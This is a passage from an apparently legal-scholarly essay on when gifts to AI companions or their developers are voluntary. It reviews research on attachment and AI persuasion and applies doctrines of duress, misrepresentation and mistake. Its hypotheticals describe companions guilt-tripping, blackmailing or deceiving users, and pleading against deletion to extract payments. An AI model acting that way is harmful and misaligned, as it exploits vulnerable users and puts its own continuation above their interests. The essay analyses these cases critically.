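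About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. The AI's design accounts for only a small part of this. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a colder one. The difference was about 9 points for people who also discussed emotional subjects. An examiner who sees the pattern in a giver therefore can't assume that the company's design produced it.

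After a month in the trial, people who had used the warmer versions were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, while a single conversation had no clear effect. Their belief could still be correct, but a company that benefits from a gift may have helped create the belief that prompted it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar length by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers allowed for time spent using the chatbot, but those advantages faded with heavy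 use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

Overall, participants ended the month less lonely and less sociable, and OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found the same. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, and lonely people may have more time to talk.

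Other studies have found clearer benefits. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, at least for a while. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. But another study found that texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Huntington notes that New York State gives older people free AI companions and that users have reported good experiences. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a newer study.

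Kirk's trial found no lasting benefit, but it mainly compared warm AI with cold AI, so it does not show that a companion is no better than nothing. The participants were also ordinary adults who talked to an AI because the study required it. A grieving man who sought out a companion might gain much more, or become much more dependent. If he can explain what it did for him, the trial's average result is a poor reason to disbelieve him.

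### From minutes to money

These researchers counted minutes, messages and forum posts, or asked people how they felt. None of them measured gifts to a companion. If a person stays 80 seconds longer because a chatbot hinted at a secret, that does not show she would give a companion her savings for the same reason.

The nearest evidence concerns subscriptions, which differ from gifts because the payer gets a service in return. When De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika users, a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. They found that lifetime subscribers felt closer to their Replikas than people who paid by the month or year. Closeness may have led lifetime subscribers to pay more, or having paid may have made them feel more committed.

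A court therefore cannot use this research to estimate how likely it is that an attached person gave unwillingly. An expert witness who called a giver "addicted" because he used a companion for three hours a day would be going well beyond the evidence, since the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under 28 minutes a day.

### Signs that attachment has impaired a giver's choice

The research is more useful for suggesting what to look for in one person's records. Nobody has tested the following signs on real gifts, and each can have an innocent explanation, so an examiner should not add them up into a score.

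Isolation matters most when it grew during the relationship. Many people turn to a companion because they are already alone, which explains the attachment but does not suggest that anyone cut them off. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to care for. The examiner can compare how often the giver saw other people before and after the companion arrived, and read the companion's replies when he mentioned them. Knox and colleagues cite a user whose Replika had said several times that it preferred the user not to date anyone else. By contrast, about 23% of ChatGPT's text messages in Fang and colleagues' trial reminded people of the value of human connections, according to an automated count. Messages like that in the giver's logs would support the recipient's case that the gift was voluntary.

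Someone who loves a companion will naturally fear losing it, but the fear becomes suspicious when the giver thought that only a payment would prevent the loss. The examiner should find out what he expected to happen if he gave nothing, and who had led him to expect it. His fear may have been well founded, since companies do retire models and go bankrupt. The examiner should then check whether the gift could have helped prevent the loss. Paying a trustee to cover the subscription might help, but one person's donation is unlikely to stop a large company from retiring a model.

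Escalating payments are easy to find in bank statements. Suppose a man moves from a $20 subscription to a $300 lifetime plan, then sends the company $2,000 in March and $15,000 in June. Donors to ordinary charities also give more as they become more committed, so the amounts alone prove little. It would be more worrying if he had written that he no longer enjoyed the conversations, like the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The clearest evidence of lost control would be repeated failed attempts to stop, such as cancelling the subscription on Monday and sending $500 on Tuesday.

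The date of the gift can matter as much as its size. An examiner should check whether it followed a bereavement, a breakup, an update or an announcement that a model would soon be retired. After Replika's change in 2023, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data ended nearly a month later. A gift made on the night of such an announcement is weaker evidence of a settled wish than one the giver confirms three months later. Even so, people often make wills after a funeral because the death has made them think about their own, and that is a good reason.

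The examiner should look just as hard for signs that the widower gave freely. He may have turned down earlier requests for money, told his son what he was planning, or set aside enough to live on before giving anything. If he spent a two-week holiday without opening the app and made the gift a month after he came home, dependence is a poor explanation for the gift, however much he says he loves Iris.

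## Weighing persuasion by the AI

A giver who loves her AI companion may have thought of the gift herself. If the companion suggested it, the examiner has to ask how much its arguments influenced her decision and whether it argued fairly. Experiments help answer the first question, but only for small sums. The second is partly philosophical, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

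### What people did after talking to an AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions. For example, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. But a person can agree that a cause is good without ever giving to it, so a court needs evidence about what people do.

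Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether an AI could persuade people to act, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. With most of them, the AI argued for signing a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers had told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The rest chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Signing required a name and an email address. The persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions, but only by an average of 8 pence, from bonuses of 50 pence to £4.

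The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. With so few versions they could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the effects are not closely linked. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the signatures it gained came from people who already had.

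An examiner can't rule out persuasion just because the giver's opinions stayed the same. A woman who has thought for years that digital minds deserve protection may have given only because her AI companion asked her one evening. Her long-held view would still be some evidence that the gift was voluntary, since she acted on it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set an AI against professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour plus prizes for the best. Participants exchanged messages for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. They did not know which, and afterwards they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something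 else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. (An earlier version of the paper put these figures at 17.2 and 6.4 pence.)

The researchers had told the AI to use one approach, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet participants also rated it above the canvassers for stirring their emotions, drawing them from small commitments into larger ones, and making them imagine regretting not giving. Some of this may be a halo effect, since people who liked the AI might have rated it higher on everything. Still, an examiner who has read only the company's instructions to an AI companion can't be sure which tactics it used, and needs the chat logs as well.

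About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 to keep or donate and could no longer detect any effect on donations. The effect of a single conversation seems to wear off, but an AI companion can return to the subject every evening, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect then lasts or grows.

### When researchers told an AI to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health, and used Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal of winning people over. They told one to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants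 read cards with one-sided arguments instead of using the AI.

In the policy experiments, participants could donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a civic group that matched their final view, not knowing that the group was invented. The AI instructed to manipulate used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Almost the same share of participants donated in the two groups, 14.7% and 14.6%. Among people who read the cards, 12.1% donated, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and no tactic was significantly associated with action.

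These results limit what both sides can argue in court. A challenger who finds guilt-tripping in the logs has not shown that it worked, and a company can't use the fact that few users gave as proof that its companion behaved well. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as wrong whether or not it succeeds.

If an expert witness uses software to count the manipulative messages in a giver's logs, the judge should still read the disputed ones. In one study, an AI system doing this task was right on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. The messages disputed in a lawsuit will mostly be difficult ones.

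### Closeness and giving

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) measured donations, which the studies of attachment did not, though the donations were to a charity rather than to the AI. In the study, 360 people chatted for three minutes with one of eight chatbots collecting for an invented wildlife charity, and then each person was given a virtual €10 to divide. Each chatbot was either hopeful or gloomy, commanding or meek, and emotional or rational. None of the eight personalities made a significant difference to the amount people gave. The gloomy chatbots made people feel worse and trust them less, but if anything collected slightly more.

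People who felt closer to their chatbot gave more, by about €1.00 for each step on a seven-step scale. The closeness may not have caused the larger gifts, because the researchers did not control how close anyone felt, and generous people may simply warm to fundraisers. This weakens the link as evidence for a challenger to cite against a companion. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbots raised donations.

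Telling people that an AI is asking may offer little protection. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which participants knew the appeal they were reading came from an AI. They were willing to give an average of 69.8 tokens out of 100 when the appeal used the first person, and 44.8 when it used the third. An AI companion that asks for help with its own upkeep will naturally use the first person.

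### From a £1 bonus to life savings

Applying these percentages to a large gift would be a mistake. At 21.3%, the widower in Fresno would give away $19,170 of his $90,000 savings after a ten-minute chat, which is absurd.

The money in the experiments was a windfall that participants had held for a few minutes. They didn't need it for rent, and refusing a good cause over 50 pence can feel mean. The researchers were also paying them to sit and listen. Someone who is thinking of giving away her savings usually has weeks to reconsider, and may have a spouse who objects or a bank that asks questions. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate an AI's ability to persuade someone to make a large gift.

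Other differences suggest the opposite. The participants were talking to a stranger, while a companion may have talked with the giver every night for three years and know what they fear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that nobody has tested large or recurring donations. The DeepMind researchers list companionship and romance among the untested settings. In their project, results from one setting did not reliably predict results in another, even when the stakes were tiny. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour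 outside it.

The experiments show that an AI can persuade people to act, sometimes more effectively than professionals can. They don't show how often an AI could persuade someone to give it their life savings, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to find out. The companies probably have the best evidence. A developer that tests two versions of a companion on different users, as software firms routinely do, can see which version brings in more gifts. A challenger should ask for the records of such tests.

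### Estimating the chance that the AI caused the gift

With the right records, a court could estimate how likely it is that a gift would not have happened without the AI. Let p0 be the share of people who give without the AI's influence, and p1 the share who give with it. The estimate is:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 people in 100 would give to a cause unprompted, and 15 in 100 give after an AI has argued for it. Ten of the 15 would have given anyway, and the other five gave because of the AI. So the chance that any one of the 15 gave because of the AI is 5/15, or about 33%.

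The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike at the outset, which random assignment ensures in an experiment. It also assumes that the AI deterred nobody, which may be false because some people dislike it when a chatbot asks for money. If the AI had deterred four of the ten people who would have given unprompted, only six of the 15 givers would have given anyway, and the chance that a giver gave because of the AI would be 9/15, or 60%. When an AI might have deterred people, the formula gives the minimum chance.

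DeepMind's policy experiments provide real figures for both rates. In them, 147 of the 1,218 people who read the cards donated, as did 175 of the 1,193 who talked to the AI when it was instructed to manipulate them. The petition experiments provide only the increase in signatures, so the table combines it with three invented starting rates.

| Case | p0 | p1 | Chance that the AI made the difference |
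|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, donating part of a bonus | 12.1% | 14.7% | 18% |
| DeepMind, investing a bonus | 52.1% | 62.3% | 16% |
| Petition, invented p0 of 5% | 5% | 24.7% | 80% |
| Petition, invented p0 of 20% | 20% | 39.7% | 50% |
| Petition, invented p0 of 50% | 50% | 69.7% | 28% |

The 18% figure for donations is very uncertain. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about a third. It also measures only what the AI added to the effect of a set of persuasive cards, because the comparison group had read the cards.

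Whether an increase of 19.7 points means that the AI probably caused a given signature depends on how many people would have signed anyway. To pass the 50% threshold for "more likely than not", the AI must more than double the signing rate. Some American courts have used the same rule of thumb to decide whether a chemical caused a person's illness.

Because large gifts are rare, small effects on how often people give them matter more than they seem to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one user in 10,000 would give a developer most of her savings unprompted, and four in 10,000 do so when the companion asks. The AI has raised the rate by only 0.03 percentage points, but the chance that it caused any particular gift is 75%. A company could truthfully say that its companion "hardly affects" what users give and still be responsible for most of the large gifts it receives.

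The formula describes a group, and the giver may differ from that group. If the widower had been supporting AI welfare organisations for ten years before he met Iris, the court should compare him with other long-term supporters, whose p0 is much higher. It should also count only gifts of about the same size. A man who would have sent the company $500 out of gratitude, but sent $60,000 after Iris argued for it, would have given something anyway, but that doesn't answer his son's complaint. In the earlier analysis of the Save the Children experiment, the AI got 6 more people in every 100 to donate than the canvassers did, and also raised the average donation among those who gave by about 13 pence.

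### Why a gift the AI caused can still be free

Suppose a documentary about a famine raises the share of viewers who donate from 2% to 10%. By the formula, there is an 80% chance that any one donor would not have donated without seeing it. Few people would call those donations involuntary, because the viewers gave in response to learning that people were starving.

Other people influence almost every gift, so a challenger with a high figure for the AI's influence still has to show that the AI did something improper.

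A low figure doesn't settle the matter in the company's favor either. A companion might bully a woman who had already half decided to give. The average user's chance of giving anyway is little help in judging whether the bullying led her to go through with it, but the logs may help a great deal.

Judges may give the causal evidence too much weight because it comes with numbers. Voluntariness depends on *how* the AI persuaded someone, and assessing evidence of that usually takes reading and judgement. A court therefore needs some idea of what manipulation is.

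### Three accounts of manipulation

King contrasts an AI that gives someone the facts to make a well-informed decision about their health with one that uses fear to push them into an ill-informed and harmful decision. Most people would agree about these two cases, but the cases differ in both method and outcome. Whether a gift was voluntary depends on the method, and a disputed gift may combine a fair method with a bad outcome, or the reverse.

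Philosophers and lawyers have tried to say what makes a method manipulative, and three accounts are especially useful here.

Writing about online technology in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator covertly exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, so the person does not realise what is influencing them. Their view explains why people feel used when they find out, but it fits open guilt-tripping less well. A companion that complains "after everything I've done for you" hides very little, yet many people would call it manipulative.

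The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses on what the manipulator is trying to produce, which Akbulut and colleagues summarize as a "faulty mental state". That could be a false belief, guilt out of proportion to any wrong, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The account handles guilt-tripping well, because the giver owes her AI companion far less than it implies. It is less clear whose standards should be used to judge whether a state is faulty. Noggle used the manipulator's own standards in an early version of his view, but an AI may not have any. A court could instead ask what a reasonable company would have thought of the message, much as Ayres and Balkin propose for AI systems generally.

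The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an attempt to influence someone manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. This may be the easiest account for a judge to apply, because a judge can see from the logs how much time the giver had and what she knew. But it is unclear how much deliberation is sufficient. A charity's photograph of a hungry child prompts little deliberation, yet few people want courts to cancel the resulting donations. In more recent work, Sunstein has put more weight on trickery, which narrows the definition.

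The accounts agree about many cases and come apart in others:

| What the companion does | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true, relevant reasons, discloses who gains, and leaves her time to think | No | No | No |
| Gives the same reasons but conceals that the company told it to raise money | Yes | Probably, if she takes it for neutral advice | Probably |
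| Reproaches her openly until she feels guilty | Not clearly | Yes, if the guilt is out of proportion | Probably |
| Gives true reasons at two in the morning and presses her to decide that night | Not clearly | Perhaps | Yes |

The AI in the petition experiments resembles the companion in the second row because it had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Even if everything it wrote was true, it was hiding something that participants might have wanted to know. The researchers told them afterwards, but a companion company may never tell its users.

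### A sound argument from an interested speaker

Suppose a retired nurse has £200,000 and a pension that covers her needs. Her AI companion, Ada, tells her that its developer will soon retire the model it runs on, and that £20,000 in a trust would pay to keep a copy running. It says that experts disagree about whether systems like it have experiences, and that if it has them, it may have an interest in continuing. It tells her that it is not a neutral judge, that the same money would buy several thousand mosquito nets, and that she should talk to her daughter and a solicitor. All of this is true. She thinks about it for a month and sets up the trust.

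This is not manipulation under any of the three accounts. Ada has hidden nothing from the donor and has given her no false belief, and the donor has had plenty of time to reflect.

A gift isn't involuntary just because Ada was asking for itself. A cancer patient who asks friends to help pay for treatment is also asking for himself, and nobody thinks their gifts are involuntary. An interest in the outcome is a good reason to check what a speaker says, but once the nurse has checked, the argument is as good as it would have been from anyone else. If courts treated every request by an AI on its own behalf as improper, a digital mind with a real claim to help could never properly make that claim, even honestly.

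One better objection is that an interested speaker chooses which truths to tell. If Ada had left out the mosquito nets and the daughter, each remaining sentence would still have been true, but the nurse would have had a one-sided picture. An examiner can ask what a knowledgeable friend with no stake in the gift would have added, and whether it might have changed the nurse's mind.

Another concern is how much the AI says. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for champion human debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Nobody can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, which suggests that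 people were not sorting good arguments from bad. Even if the nurse accepted a sound argument, they might have accepted an unsound one too.

That worry is real, but it also applies to anyone who takes a good doctor's word about a drug. The examiner can check by asking the nurse to explain the case for the gift in her own words and to answer an obvious objection, such as that the copy might feel nothing. If she can do both, how much Ada wrote matters much less.

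The hardest objection comes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who argues that manipulation is always *careless*. A manipulator chooses whatever influence works and does not care whether it shows the other person good reasons. Suppose Ada's developer trained it to do whatever brought in money. Ada might then have argued honestly only because that worked on retired nurses, and it might have wept and begged with another user. Klenk's account could then count even Ada's sound argument as manipulation.

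It seems wrong to cancel the nurse's gift for that reason alone. She received true and relevant reasons and acted on them, and what Ada might have written to somebody else did not affect her choice. But the developer's carelessness would justify a much closer look at the logs, since Ada may have told her more than the good reasons she remembers. It would help the developer if Ada had sometimes advised users against giving when a gift would have left them short of money.

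A court may set the gift aside even if Ada's argument was completely honest. If the nurse relied on Ada for advice and the developer gains from the trust, for instance because the trustee pays the developer to run the copy, the court may presume undue influence without finding any manipulation, as happened with Miss Allcard's sisterhood. Ada's suggestion that the nurse see a solicitor would help the developer a little, but it would help far more if she had gone.

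## Checking for threats, false claims and exploitation

Ada gave the retired nurse true reasons and left her a month to think. Another companion might threaten its user, lie to her or take advantage of her at a bad moment. The law has separate rules for each of these, and some of the rules help a challenger who cannot show that the giver had a relationship of trust with the companion or its developer.

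### When a threat amounts to duress

American courts usually take their test for duress from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Under section 175, a person can withdraw from a contract if an improper threat induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Under a similar rule in the restatement of property law, a gift is made under duress if someone coerced the giver by doing or threatening something wrongful.

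Under Section 176, improper threats include threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation), to have someone prosecuted, to sue in bad faith, and to break a contract in bad faith. A threat to do something lawful may also be improper. An example in the Varsity Tutors bar-exam guide is threatening a lawsuit to extract an unrelated concession. If the resulting deal is unfair, a threat can be improper just because carrying it out would hurt the victim without much benefit to whoever made it.

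Kiener and Patterson (2026) argue in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* that pressure amounts to duress only if the person applying it breaks the rules for obtaining consent. They borrow a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty in which a customer demands entry to a nightclub's VIP area, and the club will lose $1,000 if the owner refuses. In the first case the customer threatens to stop coming, and in the second to spread false rumours. The owner feels the same pressure in both cases, but only the threat of rumours makes the owner's consent invalid, because customers are entitled to stop going to a club but not to slander it. The victim need not have lost the power to choose, since even someone at gunpoint makes a decision.

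The giver's fear still matters as evidence that the threat worked. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains that this part of the test is subjective, so even an unusually timid victim can satisfy it. A company could not defend itself by arguing that a sensible customer would have dismissed its chatbot's threat.

Three things a companion might write show how the test works:

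- **"I'll leave you unless you send the company $5,000."** People may end a relationship for any reason, including money, so this would not usually be duress between humans. Some AI systems can leave too. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, notes that Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end some conversations in August 2025, as an exploratory measure for the models' welfare. But if the user has already paid for the year, the company's product is threatening to break the company's contract.
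- **"I'll tell your wife about us unless you pay."** This is blackmail in most places, even if the secret is true. It should not matter that the app has no means of contacting her, provided the user believed it. He could have gone to the police, but that was hardly a reasonable alternative if he thought the message would reach his wife first.
- **"Pay, or you will lose me and everything we have talked about."** A buyer whose supplier threatens to hold up a delivery has an alternative if someone else sells identical goods. Nobody else sells an identical Lucas. The company may still set its own price once a subscription runs out, and a high price is not in itself a threat. An examiner should check whether the user could have exported the chats and rebuilt the companion elsewhere.

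Section 175 also covers threats from outsiders, so it could apply even if the company argues that it threatened nobody and that its chatbot is not a party to the deal. The victim can still withdraw unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal. A company that received a gift gave nothing for it, so it would have to show that it had relied materially on the money.

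### "I will suffer or be deleted unless you pay"

A companion that writes this may be making a threat, a warning or a plea. Someone making a threat says they will cause harm if they don't get their way. Someone giving a warning says the harm will come from another cause. Someone making a plea asks for help and leaves the decision to the listener. A woman who tells her friends she will die without an expensive drug is both warning them and pleading with them. When a kidnapper puts a hostage on the phone, the hostage is only pleading, but the kidnapper is using the call to make a threat.

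A companion may be in a hostage's position, because someone else decides whether to delete it. The examiner therefore needs to find out who meant to delete it and why.

The company may not have written Iris's plea. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out that chatbots often seem human because they work through human language, even if no one designed them to, and that developers may not fully control this. Iris might beg for its life because characters in stories do. But the company decides when to retire a model, so the company's records should show whether it created the danger.

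American courts have refused to find duress when the other party to a deal didn't create the danger. Kiener and Patterson cite *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), about a Picasso that a couple sold in 1938 to pay for their escape from fascist Italy. The court would not undo the sale, partly because the buyers had not caused the couple's predicament. By the same reasoning, a bankrupt company that honestly announces its closure has not threatened anyone, but a company that schedules a deletion to bring in gifts has. A harder case is a company that retires a model because it costs too much and offers to keep it for users who pay. Asking for roughly the running cost looks like an ordinary offer, but asking for $60,000 to continue a $20-a-month service looks more like a ransom.

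Whether the companion's statement is true matters as well. It contains two claims, and an engineer can check only the one about deletion.

If that claim is false and nobody at the company planned to delete Iris, the giver has a strong case for misrepresentation. She may also have one for duress, since a bluff can coerce someone who believes it.

If the deletion really is set for Friday and Iris can suffer, the giver had a very good reason to pay. It would be odd to call her gift involuntary because the news upset her, when people who are just as upset pay vets every day. But the truth of the statement does not excuse whoever caused the danger, just as kidnappers are not excused by meaning their threats. A company that would make a sentient companion suffer for money has behaved worse than one that is bluffing, even though the law does not yet treat hurting software as a crime or a tort.

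Nobody can currently tell whether the claim about suffering is true. Fortune (2026) reported experiments in which AI models repeatedly faced the same choice and came to pick an option that delivered a "euphoric" stimulus most of the time. It also described evidence that conversations with users in crisis were among the most aversive for the models. These results might reflect feelings, or only learned patterns of behaviour. They provide little evidence about whether Iris would suffer when a subscription lapses. A deleted companion presumably feels nothing, so its loss would be the life it might have had.

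Ada was honest about this with the nurse. Nobody knows whether a companion will suffer, so a company that lets its product write "I will suffer" while asking for money is taking advantage of the giver's inability to check. If the giver knew that the question was open and decided not to risk the suffering, she gave freely. She has a better complaint if she paid because she took the companion's word as fact.

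### How people respond to a pleading machine

The best-known experiment on such pleas predates modern chatbots. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. A voice then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared that it would "not brighten up again". Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after a plea and about 5 seconds without one.

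Some of those who left the robot on felt sorry for it or wanted to respect its wishes. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. The experiment is weak evidence that a plea could persuade someone to give away their savings, because people gave up nothing by leaving the robot on, and 30 of the 43 switched it off anyway.

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024), participants compared pairs of imaginary AIs that differed in 11 features. A human-like body and social capacities such as expressing emotion raised moral concern the most. A companion AI can express emotion by writing that it is frightened, whether or not it feels any fear. However, "I exist solely for you" was one of the less effective farewells in the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues. No participants in these studies were asked to pay to prevent a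 deletion.

### False statements

In English law, a misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that induces someone to enter a contract. Faraoni explains in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024) that the statement must be clearly false and must reach the person it misleads, but it does not have to be their only reason for agreeing. Opinions, vague sales talk and silence generally do not count. English judges can also set aside a gift induced by a false statement, even if whoever made the statement believed it.

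"The company will close on Friday" and "your money will go to me" are both statements of fact, and the second is false if the company keeps the money. "I love you" is much harder to challenge as false, because the challenger would have to prove what, if anything, the companion feels.

A half-truth can also be a misrepresentation. Faraoni cites a Victorian case in which a seller's solicitor said he knew of no restrictions on a piece of land, when he had not looked for any. A company might similarly tell its users that it knows of no evidence that Iris can't suffer, when nobody there has looked into the question.

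The statement also has to come from the other party or its agent, as an article in New Law Journal explains, and it is not obvious that a chatbot is either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision binds no other court, but it would be strange if a company were responsible for what its chatbot wrote about discounts and not about gifts.

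### Gifts made by mistake

Under English law, a giver may be able to recover a gift even if nobody misled her. The UK Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Pitt v Holt*, together with a second appeal in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2013). Derek Pitt suffered serious head injuries in a road accident in 1990 and received £1.2 million in damages. The money went into a trust in 1994 on professional advice. The advisers' report did not mention inheritance tax, and the trust incurred a tax bill that a slightly different trust would have avoided. The court set the trust aside.

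Under Lord Walker's test, a mistake must have caused the gift, the mistake must be serious enough, and it must be unconscionable to leave it uncorrected. The mistake will normally concern the legal nature of the transaction or a fact or point of law basic to it. Ignorance alone is not enough, and neither is a wrong prediction, but a false assumption that results from ignorance counts even if the person never put it into words. Mrs Pitt had assumed, at least tacitly, that the trust would have no bad tax effects.

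For someone who has given money to support Lucas, the distinctions might work like this:

| What the giver believed | What was true | How a court might classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas would own the money | The company owns it | Mistake about a basic fact |
| She could take the money back whenever she liked | She could not | Mistake about the legal nature of the gift |
| The company meant to keep Lucas's model running | It had already decided to retire it | Mistake about a basic fact |
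| The company would survive for ten years | It failed after two | Wrong prediction |
| She never thought about whether anyone could take over her account | Nobody could | Ignorance, unless she had tacitly assumed that someone could |
| Lucas has feelings | Nobody knows | No mistake that anyone can prove |

The last row would change if she had believed that scientists had *proved* that Lucas has feelings. She would have been mistaken about the evidence, and a court could establish that without deciding whether he has feelings.

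This doctrine suits AI well because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. The court asks what the giver believed and whether it would be unjust for the recipient to keep the money. A company that did nothing wrong may therefore have to return a gift. The doctrine also gives people who regret a gift a reason to claim mistakes they never made. Trusts and Estates' *The Scope of Pitt v Holt* observes that the ruling seems to have encouraged more people to bring claims, though it attributes this to tax. Messages the giver wrote before the gift are better evidence of what she believed than her testimony afterwards.

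### Manipulation without a lie or a threat

Faraoni thinks these doctrines miss an important kind of influence, which he calls computational manipulation. An AI system finds the weak points in someone's decision-making and uses them to steer that person into a contract. The law of misrepresentation already applies when the system makes false statements. He is concerned with systems that do this covertly and say nothing untrue.

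He imagines a 45-year-old father who sleeps badly and distrusts pills. A pill company learns from his data that he buys things when he worries about his baby's safety. It shows him real news stories about babies whose exhausted parents had accidents. His smartwatch records several nights of three hours' sleep, and he posts that he is about to take a long drive with the baby. The company then sends him an advertisement about strong men protecting their families, on a web page in his own father's favourite colour. He buys the pills at a fair price.

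Faraoni argues that no English doctrine clearly helps this man. He heard no false statement, and he felt no pressure, so there was no duress. Unconscionability requires a deal bad enough to shock the court, and this was an ordinary purchase. Contract law normally ignores motives, but Faraoni proposes that courts should consider the one the AI implanted and treat the contract as "para-void", a new category between void and voidable. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), he adds that the European Union's AI Act prohibits such manipulation but does not apply in England and Wales. He also calls for legislation in his forthcoming book, *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*.

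The gap is smaller for gifts. A man who pays £60,000 for nothing has plainly made a bad deal, so his claim would not fail, as the father's does, because the price was fair. Courts also already look into a giver's motives. Small gifts would still go unprotected, because a company that exploited someone's worst nights to collect £30 at a time might never shock a court.

His remedy is also risky, because a court that could cancel any gift whose motive somebody had cultivated would cancel many that were freely given. Charities, for example, choose their moment too, sending appeals just before Christmas. Tjong Tjin Tai, in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, notes that there is hardly any theory of why the law permits ordinary marketing or where its limits lie. Until such a theory exists, a judge would do better to look for something more specific, such as a company that recorded a user's distress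 and timed its request to match.

### Unfair bargains in American law

In American contract law, a contract is usually unconscionable only if both the bargaining process and the terms were unfair. The process may be unfair because one side hid the terms or the other had no real choice. Many courts accept less of one kind of unfairness if there is more of the other. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a shop in Washington sold goods on credit to a woman living on welfare. If she missed a payment, the contract let the shop take back things she had bought there years earlier. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce such a contract if they found it unconscionable.

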